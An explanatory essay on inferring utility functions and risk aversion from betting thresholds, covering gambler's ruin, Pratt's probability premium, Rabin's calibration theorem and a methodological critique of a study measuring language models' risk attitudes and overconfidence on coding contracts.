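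### When adding a constant seems to reverse a choice

In the LessWrong post *Quick puzzle about utility functions under affine transformations*, Liron (2016) gives vanilla ice cream a utility of 3 and chocolate a utility of 8. The agent prefers a 50% chance of chocolate to certain vanilla, because half of 8 is 4. Adding 4 to each utility should not change the agent's preferences. But vanilla now has a utility of 7 and chocolate 12, and half of 12 is only 6, so the agent appears to switch to vanilla.

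Several replies to the post found the mistake. The gamble has a second outcome, in which the agent gets no ice cream, and the first calculation implicitly gave it a utility of 0. That utility must also go up by 4. The gamble is then worth 0.5 · 12 + 0.5 · 4 = 8, which still exceeds 7 by the same margin of 1 as before. The faulty calculation added 4 to the utility of the sure option but only 2 to the expected utility of the gamble.

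One reply recommends always comparing three outcomes. Getting chocolate instead of nothing is 8/3 times as good as getting vanilla instead of nothing. On the shifted scale, the ratio is (12 − 4)/(7 − 4), which is also 8/3.

When u(0) = 0, the utility of declining a bet at a wealth of 0 drops out of the formula, so it is easy to forget to add a constant to it when adding one to the other utilities. Suppose an agent with a wealth of 0 is 50% confident of winning a bet, and winning has a utility of 1 and losing −1.5. Accepting has an expected utility of 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · (−1.5) = −0.25, so the agent declines. If someone adds 10 to the utilities of winning and losing but leaves declining at 0, accepting has an expected utility of 9.75 and wrongly appears better than declining. If they also add 10 to the utility of declining, it becomes 10, and the agent still declines.

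### Anchors at the two ends

Any two levels of wealth can fix the scale, provided that the richer one gets the larger number. The levels 0 and 1 are convenient because they are neighbours, so the recursion can start from them immediately. An observer who prefers other anchors can run the chain first and rescale afterwards. To give level j a utility of 0 and a higher level k a utility of 1, use

v(w) = [u(w) − u(j)] / [u(k) − u(j)].

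Bonanno fixes the utilities of the worst and best outcomes. In the worked example these are wealth levels of −3 and 3, so the rescaling adds 15.5 to every utility and divides the result by 17.712.

| Wealth | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale fixed at 0 and 1 | −15.5 | −5 | −1.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.667 | 2.212 |
| Scale fixed at −3 and 3 | 0 | 0.593 | 0.790 | 0.875 | 0.932 | 0.969 | 1 |

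On the new scale, every utility is a matching probability between the two extremes. An agent with no wealth should therefore accept a three-unit bet only if its confidence of winning exceeds 87.5%, compared with 60% for a unit bet. On the old scale, it would lose 15.5 or gain 2.212, so it needs odds of winning of about seven to one.

The other numbers can be read the same way. An agent that already has one unit would need 93.2% confidence to take a bet that leaves it with 3 if it wins and −3 if it loses. An agent that owes two units would need only 59.3% for the same outcomes, because it has little more to lose and much to gain. The thresholds came from different bets, so each number is a prediction that an observer could check.

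### The same number from a random walk

The figure of 0.875 is also a probability in a random process that does not involve preferences. Suppose a counter starts at 0 and moves up or down by one at each turn until it reaches 3 or −3. At each level, its probability of moving up is the agent's threshold there, such as 0.60 at 0, 0.70 at −1 and 0.55 at 2. The probability that the counter finishes at 3 is 0.875.

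Let h(w) be the probability of finishing at 3 from level w. After one move the counter is at w+1 with probability p_T(w) and at w−1 otherwise, so

h(w) = p_T(w) · h(w+1) + (1 − p_T(w)) · h(w−1).

This is the indifference equation. At the end points, h(−3) = 0 and h(3) = 1, the same anchors as in the last table. Two solutions that agree at two levels are the same function, so h(w) is the rescaled utility at every level. In particular, the counter reaches 3 before −3 with probability 0.875.

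This is the gambler's ruin problem from probability theory, in which a gambler bets one unit at a time until reaching a target or losing everything. *Once-excited random walks on general trees* (2026) gives the solution when the chance of winning can depend on the gambler's fortune. It defines a function φ that adds up products of the odds against winning, with φ(0) = 0 and φ(1) = 1. A gambler with i units and a target of N succeeds with probability φ(i)/φ(N). When the chances of winning are the agent's thresholds, φ is the utility function that Barkan and colleagues' recursion produces, on the same scale.

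The two readings agree because the agent, at its threshold, is indifferent between keeping its wealth and taking the bet. Each move of the counter therefore leaves its expected utility unchanged, and so does a whole series of moves. The series must eventually end, because from any level there is a fixed minimum chance that the next few moves all go up and finish it. It therefore amounts to a single gamble that ends at 3 with probability 0.875 and at −3 otherwise. An agent that cares only about its final wealth must be indifferent between that gamble and having nothing, which is also the first reading's result for staking three units at once.

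The counter does not forecast what would happen to the agent, because it always moves with the threshold probability, while the agent accepts only bets on which its confidence is higher. If the agent's confidence were accurate and it kept finding bets worth taking, it would reach 3 before −3 at least 87.5% of the time. An overconfident agent could do worse.

Other pairs of end points give other probabilities. *Conditional gambler's ruin problem with arbitrary winning and losing probabilities with applications* (2018) treats games with these end points as smaller games within the larger one. If the counter starts at 1 and stops at 0 or 3, it finishes at 3 with probability 1/2.212, or about 45%, where 2.212 is the utility of 3. On the original scale, the utility of any wealth above 1 is the reciprocal of the chance of climbing from 1 to that wealth before falling to 0.

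This explains why some agents' utility has an upper limit. If an agent's threshold is 60% at every level, its utility approaches 3 but never reaches it. Its counter drifts upward, and from a wealth of 1 it has a one in three chance of never falling to 0. If the threshold is 50% at every level, the counter has no drift and is certain to return to 0. The chance of reaching a target before 0 therefore shrinks towards zero as the target gets further away, and the utility grows without limit.

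### Comparing two agents

Barkan and colleagues draw the utility functions of several language models on the scale with u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1. This scale assigns the value 1 to every model's first unit of wealth, but the data don't show that two models value their first units equally. Multiplying one model's utilities by a hundred would change none of its predicted choices, so a higher curve doesn't show that a model gets more out of its wealth.

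The heights also depend on the anchors. The table gives the utilities of two agents, one that requires 55% confidence to bet at every level of wealth and one that requires 60%, first with the scale fixed at 0 and 1 and then at −8 and 8.

| Wealth | 55% agent, fixed at 0 and 1 | 60% agent, fixed at 0 and 1 | 55% agent, fixed at −8 and 8 | 60% agent, fixed at −8 and 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | −21.9 | −73.9 | 0 | 0 |
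| −4 | −6.8 | −12.2 | 0.575 | 0.804 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.833 | 0.962 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.871 | 0.975 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.948 | 0.994 |
| 8 | 4.4 | 2.9 | 1 | 1 |

On the first scale the curves meet at 0 and 1 and spread apart in both directions. Any two agents' curves would meet there, so their closeness near the anchors is no evidence that the agents are similar. The spread is also a poor measure of how different they are. These agents differ by five percentage points at every level, but the chain repeatedly multiplies the resulting difference in step ratios, and by a wealth of −8 one utility is more than three times the other. On the second scale the curves meet at the ends and differ most in the middle. The 60% agent's curve is below the other everywhere outside the anchors on the first scale, but above it everywhere between the anchors on the second.

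Adding up utilities across agents runs into the same problem. Suppose both agents owe one unit and a donor has one unit to give. Clearing the debt is worth 1.5 to the 60% agent and 1.22 to the 55% agent on the first scale, but 0.020 and 0.047 on the second. A donor who wanted to produce the most utility would help the 60% agent under the first choice of anchors and the 55% agent under the second.

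Betting thresholds do not let us compare the utilities of different people, because each threshold describes one agent's choice among its own prospects. This is an instance of an old problem in economics. Narens and Luce (1983) note that many economic theorists have thought such comparisons impossible, and they quote the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who saw no way to compare the feelings in one mind with those in another. Narens and Luce judged that attempts to solve the problem had made relatively modest progress.

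The agents' choices, however, can be compared. At a wealth of 0, the 55% agent would stake eight units if it were more than 83.3% confident, and the 60% agent would need to be more than 96.2% confident. These thresholds equal the agents' utilities at a wealth of 0 on the second scale, and a confidence level means the same thing for both agents. The thresholds show that the 60% agent is more cautious about this bet, but not which agent would be happier to win it.

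## What the thresholds say about risk aversion

Economists usually measure an agent's risk aversion by the curvature of its utility function. For bets of a single unit, the curvature and the threshold can each be calculated from the other. For larger bets, the thresholds at successive wealth levels must be combined, and slight caution about small bets can then imply that the agent refuses very favorable large ones.

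### Curvature at one level of wealth

An agent is risk averse over a range of wealth if its utility function is concave there, so that each further unit adds less utility than the one before. The second derivative, u'', describes the bend, and dividing it by the slope, u', makes the measure independent of the utility scale. Absolute risk aversion is

A(w) = −u''(w) / u'(w).

The coefficient of absolute risk aversion is positive for a risk-averse agent, zero for a risk-neutral one and negative for a risk-seeking one. Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt developed the measure independently in the 1960s. Its numerical value depends on the unit of wealth, so 0.4 per $100 is the same as 0.004 per dollar.

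The chain gives utilities only at whole units, so the derivatives have to come from differences. Central differences use the values on both sides of w:

u'(w) ≈ [u(w+1) − u(w−1)] / 2
u''(w) ≈ u(w+1) − 2u(w) + u(w−1).

In terms of utility steps, the slope is half of d(w) + d(w+1), and the second derivative is d(w+1) − d(w). This gives

A(w) ≈ 2 · [d(w) − d(w+1)] / [d(w) + d(w+1)].

The threshold p_T(w) is d(w) as a share of d(w) + d(w+1), and 1 − p_T(w) is the share of d(w+1). Substituting these shares leaves

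A(w) ≈ 2 · [p_T(w) − (1 − p_T(w))] = 4p_T(w) − 2.

In the worked example, where the thresholds fall from 0.75 to 0.55, absolute risk aversion is 1.0, 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 at wealth levels of −2 to 2. Each figure depends only on the threshold at its own level, and risk aversion is positive exactly when that threshold is above one half. Barkan and colleagues estimated risk aversion by differentiating the recovered functions numerically. With central differences, this exactly reverses the recursion and gives back the thresholds on a different scale. Another formula for the derivatives would only mix in thresholds from neighbouring levels.

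Alaoui and Penta (2025), in *What's in a u?*, argue that the diminishing value of money is only one source of risk aversion, alongside an independent attitude to risk. A betting threshold reflects both, so curvature in the recovered utility function does not have to mean that money matters less to a richer agent.

### Pratt's probability premium

Pratt connected risk aversion to betting odds in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large* (1964). For a bet that wins or loses an amount h, the probability premium is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing when the agent is indifferent between accepting and refusing the bet. For a unit bet, the premium is 2p_T(w) − 1, or 20 percentage points for an agent with a threshold of 60%.

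If u is smooth and h is small, u(w+h) and u(w−h) are approximately u(w) ± h·u'(w) + ½h²·u''(w). Putting these into the indifference equation gives

u(w) ≈ u(w) + (2p − 1) · h · u'(w) + ½h² · u''(w),

and so 2p − 1 ≈ ½ · h · A(w). With h = 1 this is again A(w) ≈ 4p − 2. Eeckhoudt and Laeven (2015), in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large under Rank-Dependent Utility*, define the premium as the excess of p over one half, which is half of Pratt's figure, so their formula has a quarter in place of the half.

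The risk premium, the sure amount an agent would give up to avoid an even-odds bet of h either way, is approximately ½h²·A(w), where A(w) is the agent's absolute risk aversion at wealth w. An agent that requires a 60% chance of winning to accept a bet of one unit either way would therefore pay about 0.2 units to avoid the same bet at even odds.

The probability premium shrinks in proportion to the stake. If an agent requires 60% confidence to bet $100, a smooth utility function implies a threshold of about 55% for $50 and 51% for $10. At small enough stakes, an agent that maximises expected utility should be almost risk neutral. Much of the later argument about risk aversion started from the observation that people are noticeably risk averse even at small stakes.

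### Thresholds of three familiar functions

If u(w) = w, the threshold is one half at every level of wealth, as the earlier calculation showed.

The exponential function u(w) = −e^(−cw), with c > 0, has the same absolute risk aversion, c, everywhere. Each utility step is e^(−c) times the one before, so the odds against winning at the threshold are also e^(−c). The threshold is therefore constant, and

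c = ln(p / (1 − p)).

A constant threshold of 60% gives c = 0.405, close to the 0.4 from central differences. The approximation gets worse as caution increases. At a threshold of 90%, the exact value is 2.197, but central differences give 1.6. They can never give more than 2, because no threshold exceeds 100%.

For u(w) = ln w, the threshold is ln(w/(w−1)) / ln((w+1)/(w−1)), and absolute risk aversion is exactly 1/w.

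| Wealth w | Threshold, logarithmic utility | 4p_T(w) − 2 | Exact value, 1/w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.631 | 0.524 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.550 | 0.201 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.525 | 0.100 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.5025 | 0.010 | 0.01 |

Falling thresholds like these suggest decreasing absolute risk aversion, which most economists consider realistic for people. But an agent with logarithmic utility and one unit of wealth would never bet it unless it were certain to win, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The function is also undefined for an agent in debt. Wakker (2005), in *Formalizing reference dependence and initial wealth in Rabin's calibration theorem*, mentions the usual remedy, which is to add a constant to wealth and interpret the constant as the agent's initial holdings. With u(w) = ln(w + 10), the threshold falls from 63.1% at a wealth of −8 to 52.5% at 0 and 51.4% at 8.

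### From small bets to large ones

An agent that always requires 60% confidence has a utility below 3 however rich it becomes, while losing two units from a wealth of 0 lowers its utility by 3.75. It therefore refuses to risk two units on a 50% chance of winning, whatever the prize. If a unit is $100, it turns down a coin flip between losing $200 and winning a billion dollars. It would risk two units for a large enough prize only if its confidence of winning exceeded 3.75/6.75, or 55.6%.

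Even a threshold of 51%, which is close to neutral, makes the agent refuse some coin flips whatever the prize. Gains can add at most 25.5 to its utility, while losing 17 units subtracts 24.8 and losing 18 subtracts 26.9. The agent would therefore risk 17 units on a coin flip for a prize of 92, but it would not risk 18 for any prize. In general, an agent with a constant threshold p above one half refuses every even-odds bet that risks at least ln 2 / ln(p/(1−p)) units.

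The same refusals follow if the thresholds vary but are all at least 60%, because each step up in utility is then at most two thirds of the one before, and each step down is at least one and a half times the one above it. Caution that stops at some level of wealth still has large effects. Suppose that an agent requires 60% at every wealth up to 8 and is risk neutral beyond that. An extra unit at a wealth of 8 is then worth only 0.039 times as much as the unit from 0 to 1, and at a wealth of 0 the agent needs a prize of 31 units before it will risk two units on a coin flip.

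The range of wealth the thresholds cover limits how far an observer can extend such predictions. The worked example has no thresholds above a wealth of 2. At a wealth of 0, its agent would lose 5 in utility if it lost two units, and could gain at most 2.212 on the measured part of the curve. If the agent were risk neutral from a wealth of 3 onwards, it would risk those two units at even odds for a prize of nine. If its threshold stayed at 55%, its utility gain could never exceed 4.667, so it would refuse the bet whatever the prize. The measured thresholds are consistent with both cases.

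Observers often fill such gaps by fitting an exponential or power function, which can cause another error when choices are noisy. Suppose that two agents have thresholds of 55% and 60%, but their choices approach a coin toss as the difference in utility between accepting and declining shrinks. In the common logit model with a sensitivity of 10, the 60% agent declines 92% of even-odds unit bets at a wealth of 0, and the 55% agent declines 75%. At a wealth of 8, the 60% agent declines 52% and the 55% agent declines 56%. The more cautious agent now bets more often because its utility differences have shrunk faster, which makes its choices closer to random.

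In *Risk Aversion Reversals*, Sung and Wincelberg (2026) prove that exponential and power functions always produce reversals of this kind somewhere, however much the noise differs between the two agents. In their example, Anne and Bob choose between a sure $10 and an even chance of $4 or $16. Anne takes the sure sum 65% of the time and Bob 62%, and in the fitted model Anne is more risk averse. With every sum tripled, the model predicts that Anne takes the sure sum 69% of the time and Bob 74%. Sung and Wincelberg recommend other families of functions that avoid this defect, such as mixtures of two exponentials.

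### Rabin's calibration theorem

In *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory: A Calibration Theorem* (2000), the economist Matthew Rabin proved the general result without choosing a particular utility function. He assumed only that utility increases with wealth and is concave. If such an agent would turn down an even-odds bet to win $110 or lose $100 at every level of wealth, it must also turn down every even-odds bet that could lose $1,000, however large the prize.

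Cox and Sadiraj, in *Small- and Large-Stakes Risk Aversion*, give a short proof with a slightly weaker bound. Refusing the bet means that the next $110 adds no more utility than the last $100, so the average dollar above the agent's wealth is worth at most 10/11 of the average dollar below it. Because u is concave, the slope at w + 110 is no greater than the average slope above w, and the slope at w − 100 is no less than the average slope below w. Hence

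u'(w + 110) ≤ (10/11) · u'(w − 100).

The two points are $210 apart, so the value of an extra dollar falls by at least a factor of 10/11 with every $210. The utility of any gain is then at most

210 · u'(w) · (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 2,310 · u'(w).

As wealth falls, the value of a dollar grows at the same rate, and after eight steps of $210 the loss in utility exceeds 2,310 · u'(w). An agent that refuses the small bet at every level of wealth must therefore refuse any even-odds bet that risks $1,680, however much it could win. Wakker applies the same argument to a bet that wins $11 or loses $10, and finds that as wealth rises by $2,100, the value of a dollar must fall to less than a ten-thousandth of its starting value.

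Rabin's bet corresponds to quite a low unit-bet threshold. Collins (2019) observes in *What can we infer about someone who rejects a 50:50 bet* that the least risk-averse person who refuses Rabin's bet at every level of wealth is close to indifferent at every level, and so has roughly exponential utility. Aumann and Serrano's index of riskiness gives the relevant curve. The index is the reciprocal of the absolute risk aversion at which an exponential agent is indifferent to a bet, and it is about $1,100 for this bet. An agent with that curve has a threshold of 52.3% for an even bet of $100, and refuses every coin flip that risks more than about $763.

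### Does the caution last as wealth changes?

Collins argues that the absurdity comes from the assumption that the agent refuses the small bet however rich it is. A person with logarithmic utility refuses to risk $100 for $110 only while she has less than $1,100. He also cites experiments that Charles Holt and Susan Laury published in 2002, in which a flexible utility function with decreasing absolute risk aversion fitted both small and large gambles without absurd results.

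Rabin had anticipated this objection and gave an example that limits the range of wealth. Someone who has $290,000 and would refuse the small bet at any wealth up to $300,000 must also refuse an even-odds bet to lose $1,000 or win $718,190. Collins reworked the proof, corrected several formulas in its appendix and confirmed this refusal. He adds that the person need not be so rich, since the same refusal follows for anyone who would turn down the small bet over a wealth range of about $10,000. For the bet of $10 against $11, Wakker considers a range of $5,000 enough.

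The dispute is therefore about how people's caution changes over a few thousand dollars, and a single refusal cannot settle it. In the forum post *Rabin's Paradox*, several readers objected that a student may refuse to risk $100 because losing it would upset the month's budget. The author replied that the experiment on students had used $10 and $11, and that if people with very different wealth all refuse such bets, it would be a remarkable coincidence for each of them to be just below the wealth at which they would start accepting. The threshold method measures the same agent's caution at each level of wealth, so it doesn't need this inference, but it works only over the range that the bets cover.

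### Wealth or income?

Cox and Sadiraj accept Rabin's theorem but deny that it refutes expected utility theory, because the axioms do not specify what the outcomes are. If the outcomes are gains and losses instead of total wealth, refusing a small bet at every level of wealth puts only one constraint on the utility function, and it does not follow that marginal utility declines geometrically. In their example, an agent's utility from an income of y dollars is y^0.9 when y is at least 1, and 0.1 + 0.9y when it is less. At every level of wealth, this agent refuses to risk $100 to win $110 on a coin flip, but would risk $1,680 to win $3,412.

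Wakker replies that defining utility over income amounts to reference dependence, the idea that people judge outcomes as changes from some starting point. He considers this part of prospect theory and a major departure from expected utility. Rabin himself had suggested loss aversion, a form of reference dependence, as the most likely explanation.

The agent in Cox and Sadiraj's example has a threshold of 58.8% for even bets of $100 at every level of wealth. An observer using the recursion would infer an exponential utility function over wealth and wrongly predict that the agent refuses every coin flip that risks $200, whatever the prize. The agent would accept one for a prize of $321.

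### Other risks in the background

People are usually uncertain about their wealth when they are offered a bet. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2020), in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, show that this makes small-stakes caution harder to defend under almost any theory. If an agent already faces a large enough independent risk, adding a small favourable bet raises or leaves unchanged its chance of ending up above any given level of wealth. Anyone who prefers more money to less should then accept the bet, whether or not they maximise expected utility. For the bet of $110 against $100, a standard deviation in wealth of $1,557 is enough if wealth follows a Laplace distribution, which has thicker tails than the normal distribution. An investor with $100,000 in an index fund faces a standard deviation of about $1,000 over a day and $15,000 over a year.

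For a unit bet with confidence p, the riskiness index in this condition is 1/ln(p/(1−p)). At 60% confidence the index is about 2.5 units, and a Laplace risk with a standard deviation of 3.5 units is enough to make accepting the bet the better choice. An agent with that much uncertainty about its other holdings and a threshold above 60% must be ignoring that uncertainty when it decides. Many people seem to do this. Mu and colleagues cite a survey in which 71% of a bank's clients, with a median wealth above $10 million, refused a hypothetical coin flip to win $550 or lose $500.

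### Whose probabilities?

Rabin's agent believes the coin is fair. Whitmeyer (2025) asks in *Calibrating the Subjective* what follows if the observer does not know the agent's belief. Someone might refuse to risk $100 for $110 because she thinks her chance of winning is only 47%. She would expect to lose $1.30 whatever her wealth, so she could always refuse and still be risk neutral. If she is risk neutral, she would also risk $1,000 for $1,200 on the same event.

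Whitmeyer proves that when the belief is unknown, a risk-averse agent who refuses one bet must refuse another on the same event only if the other bet has at least as large a loss and no better ratio of gain to loss. Rabin's extreme conclusions therefore no longer follow. For example, an agent who refuses to risk $100 to win $110 must also refuse to risk $1,000 to win $1,000, but may still risk $1,000 to win $1,200, or even $50 to win $50.

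Whitmeyer argues that no number of further choices would reveal the belief and bring Rabin's result back if utility is state-dependent, meaning that the value of money depends on whether the event happens. An agent that thinks an event unlikely but cares a great deal about money when it happens can make the same choices as one that thinks it likely and cares less. The proof does not need state-dependent utility, because Whitmeyer's counterexample is an ordinary function of wealth. For laboratory bets with announced odds, Whitmeyer follows de Finetti, who denied that objective probabilities exist, and asks why the agent should adopt the announced ones. This argument is less persuasive for a coin than for a question about the agent's own abilities, where nobody can announce the odds.

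The threshold method uses the agent's stated probability, which removes the freedom that Whitmeyer relies on but makes everything the method implies about risk aversion depend on that statement. If the agent always acted on a confidence ten percentage points below the one it stated, an agent with a stated threshold of 60% would really start betting at 50%, and its utility function would be a straight line.

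## The experiment that applied the method to language models

Barkan and colleagues set out to learn whether language models can predict which programming tasks they will solve, and whether failure makes them choose tasks more carefully. In an appendix, they recovered the models' utility functions to check whether the models' decisions follow from the confidence they report. The study came out in December 2025 and was presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. It covers Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models, up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

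### Nine coding contracts

In the experiment that supplied the data, the model plays a freelance programmer who is offered nine contracts in a row, each to write a Python function. A correct function earns $1, and a function that fails any test costs $1. The model replies to each offer with one line giving its likelihood of success as a percentage, then YES or NO. If it accepts, it writes the code and learns whether the code passed. After every contract it learns its total profit, and all earlier offers, decisions and results stay in the conversation. Each accepted contract is therefore a $1 bet, and the model's wealth is its running profit.

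The tasks come from BigCodeBench, a public set of 1,140 Python problems. Barkan and colleagues kept only the 271 problems that every model solved and the 193 that every model failed. They then listed all 512 possible sequences of nine solvable and unsolvable contracts and filled each position with a random problem of the right kind. A model that accepted every contract, or declined every one, would break even on average. A model that accepted every solvable contract and declined every unsolvable one would earn 50 cents per contract. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after this work, so Barkan and colleagues replaced the problems that turned out to be of the wrong kind for those two models.

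A model that can reason privately might solve the problem before stating its confidence. To prevent this, Barkan and colleagues set the reasoning budget to zero, so the model gives both the percentage and the decision immediately.

The models differed in how much they learned. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half of the offers, and its profits rose, although its average stated confidence fell only a little. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour, and its profit was still near zero. Every model's average stated confidence stayed above 50%.

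### From decisions to a utility curve

Each model made 4,608 decisions, nine in each of 512 separate conversations. Barkan and colleagues grouped the decisions by the model's wealth at the time of the offer, which ranged from −8 to 8. Within each group, they looked for the stated-confidence cut-off that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones.

Suppose a model made ten decisions at a wealth of 1. It declined at 60%, 70%, 75%, 80% and 85%, and it accepted once at 80%, twice at 90% and twice at 95%. Any cut-off between 85% and 90% classifies nine of the ten correctly, missing only the contract accepted at 80%, and no other cut-off does as well. The rule does not pick a point inside that gap, but the choice affects the curve. A threshold of 85% makes the second unit of wealth worth 18% as much as the first, and a threshold of 90% makes it worth 11%.

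The best cut-offs serve as the thresholds p_T(w) in the recursion. Barkan and colleagues estimate risk aversion from the resulting curve, and with central differences their estimate equals 4p_T(w) − 2.

The curve describes all 512 conversations together. A single conversation contains only nine decisions at a few levels of wealth, so its thresholds would be impossible to locate. Pooling the conversations assumes that the model has the same thresholds in each one.

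Barkan and colleagues report two main results besides the rising utility functions, which the recursion guarantees. First, a threshold correctly predicts nearly all of each model's decisions. Second, risk aversion is positive at every level of wealth for every model. For most models it is roughly constant from a wealth of −2 upwards and lower below that. They conclude that the models are approximately rational given their stated probabilities, and that the models' poor results come from overconfidence.

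### How well a threshold fits

Accuracy close to 100% means more when a model's decisions are more evenly divided between accepting and declining. If a model accepts nine contracts out of ten, a cut-off of zero classifies 90% of its decisions correctly, whatever its confidence was. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined about half of the later contracts, so a cut-off that ignored its stated confidence would get only about half of those decisions right.

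The score also depends on how many decisions there are at each level of wealth. Barkan and colleagues average the accuracy over levels and describe the result as the fraction of decisions that the threshold predicts. That description is right only if the average weights each level by its number of decisions. In a simple average, a level with two decisions counts as much as a level with a thousand, and two decisions are easy to fit. Suppose an agent decides on each contract by tossing a coin, and makes only two decisions at some level, at different stated confidences. In three cases out of four, some cut-off fits both decisions, and in the fourth the best cut-off fits one, so the agent scores 87.5% on average. With only one decision, it would always score 100%.

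A model makes very few decisions at the extreme wealth levels. To have a wealth of 8 when the ninth contract arrives, it must have accepted and completed all of the first eight. Only two of the 512 sequences begin with eight solvable contracts, so the threshold at a wealth of 8 is based on at most two decisions. The same limit applies at −8. The table shows how many decisions a model that accepted every contract would make at each level.

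| Wealth when the contract arrives | Decisions at each such level |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,260 |
| 1 or −1 | 748 |
| 2 or −2 | 488 |
| 3 or −3 | 228 |
| 4 or −4 | 136 |
| 5 or −5 | 44 |
| 6 or −6 | 24 |
| 7 or −7 | 4 |
| 8 or −8 | 2 |

Only 74 of the 4,608 decisions would be made at a wealth of 5 or more, and another 74 at −5 or less. The numbers for real models differ because a model's wealth doesn't change when it refuses a contract. A model that recognised every unsolvable contract would never go into debt, so the experiment would give no information about its utility below −1. Barkan and colleagues define a group for every wealth level from −8 to 8 but state no minimum number of decisions per group.

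The decisions are not independent either. The 4,608 positions draw on only 464 problems, so if a model is oddly confident about one problem, that affects about ten conversations.

Even so, the stated confidence is clearly related to the decision, at least for models that declined many contracts. Part of the agreement may come from the format, since the model writes the percentage just before it writes YES or NO.

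### Why every threshold exceeds one half

Positive risk aversion at every level means that every fitted threshold is above 50%. For an agent whose reports match its beliefs, this would indicate a concave utility function. But other features of the experiment could also explain a high threshold.

The prompt may itself have raised the models' thresholds. It sets the goal of maximising profit, which on its own calls for a threshold of 50%. But it also warns that some contracts are very hard, and tells the model to "decline any contract on which you're not confident you can succeed". It adds that a past failure on an accepted contract is a sign of overconfidence, and that the model should be more judicious in future. Few people would call themselves confident of success at 55%, so a model that followed this advice would have thresholds well above one half, whatever its attitude to risk. The experiment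 did not include a version of the prompt without the advice, so we cannot tell from the data whether a high threshold came from the advice or from risk aversion.

Another is overconfidence. Before the paper appeared, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, calculated what different cut-offs would earn on similar contracts. In that calculation the models only stated their confidence, and a fixed rule made the decisions. When half of the contracts are solvable, the expected profit per contract is

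½ · (share of solvable contracts accepted − share of unsolvable contracts accepted).

GPT-4.1 was so confident that a 50% cut-off accepted every contract and made no profit. Its most profitable cut-off was 97%, which earned about 10 cents per contract. A version of GPT-4.1 that had learned to discount its estimates and maximized expected profit would accept a contract only when its estimate was above 97%. Applying the recursion to that threshold would make it look extremely risk-averse, with the second dollar worth only 3% as much as the first.

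Several models accepted far fewer contracts by the ninth offer, while their average stated confidence fell much less. Barkan and colleagues also treat this difference as a sign of risk aversion. But the size of the drop in accepted contracts depends mainly on how many of a model's estimates lie close to its threshold. If a risk-neutral model states 53% on most contracts and later lowers its estimates by five points, it goes from accepting most contracts to declining them. The argument is stronger when the average stated confidence is far above 50%, because a risk-neutral model would then have few reasons to decline.

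### Less caution in debt

For most models, the estimated risk aversion drops when wealth is below −2. Barkan and colleagues suggest that this resembles a weak form of prospect theory, in which people take more risks after losses. The estimates stay positive, whereas in standard prospect theory absolute risk aversion becomes negative below the reference point.

The same drop could occur because conversations with low thresholds are more likely to go into debt. A conversation reaches −5 only if the model has accepted at least five unsolvable contracts, which a model with a high threshold seldom does. Suppose the same model has a threshold of 60% in half of its conversations and 80% in the other half, perhaps because of random variation in how it reads the instructions. Suppose also that it states more than 60% on 80% of the unsolvable contracts, and more than 80% on 40% of them. If a sequence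 opens with five unsolvable contracts, the model accepts all five in 33% of the conversations with the 60% threshold and 1% of those with the 80% threshold. Of the conversations that reach −5 this way, 97% have the 60% threshold. The fitted threshold at −5 would therefore be close to 60%, even though half of all conversations have a threshold of 80% and the threshold never changes within a conversation.

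Similar selection occurs at high wealth, but it is weaker if the model is more confident about the contracts it can complete. If the model states a confidence above 60% on 95% of the solvable contracts and above 80% on 75% of them, 77% of the conversations that go straight up to 5 are lenient. In this example, the fitted threshold would fall more in debt than in profit, the pattern Barkan and colleagues found. To distinguish selection from a real effect of debt, an experimenter could assign the model's starting balance at random.

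### Wealth or experience

A model's wealth also reflects its past. A model with a wealth of −3 has failed at least three times, and it is prompted to treat its failures as warnings. If its threshold rises with each failure, a utility function over wealth cannot describe its behaviour, because two conversations with the same wealth can have different histories. For example, a model has a wealth of 0 after declining eight contracts or after winning four and losing four. For a model that accepts everything, 512 of the 1,260 decisions at a wealth of 0 are first contracts, accepted without any experience.

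There is some evidence that the thresholds did move. The abstract of an earlier version of *Do LLMs Know What They Are Capable Of?* attributes the improved results of the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 to increasing risk aversion, which would raise their thresholds. The published paper instead describes the models as risk averse from the beginning, so that a modest fall in their overconfidence is enough to make them decline many more contracts. Only this second explanation, in which confidence falls below a fixed threshold, is compatible with a single utility function of wealth. Fitting separate thresholds to the first and last contracts at a wealth of 0 would help to decide between the two explanations, and the data contain several hundred first contracts for every model.

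### Gambles with announced odds

Other researchers have since measured models' attitudes to risk without asking for their confidence. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, a study from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure sum and a gamble with stated even odds. In the basic version, the gamble pays 20 tokens or nothing, and the sure sum ranges from 5 to 15 tokens. The researchers presented each choice 50 times and estimated the certainty equivalent, the sure sum that the model finds as good as the gamble. A risk-neutral model gambles when the sure sum is 9 tokens and is indifferent when it is 10. If it takes the sure 10, the estimate is about 9.5, so the study uses 9.5 as its figure for risk neutrality.

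GPT-4.1 had a certainty equivalent of 7.57. With an exponential utility function, this would imply a threshold of roughly 60% for an even bet of ten tokens. GPT-4.1 was thus risk averse in both studies, and overconfidence about its own abilities could not explain the result in this one. The certainty equivalent rose to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The smaller versions of these models changed less regularly, and GPT-5.4 nano was more risk averse than its predecessors, but by GPT-5.6 all sizes were within half a token of risk neutrality.

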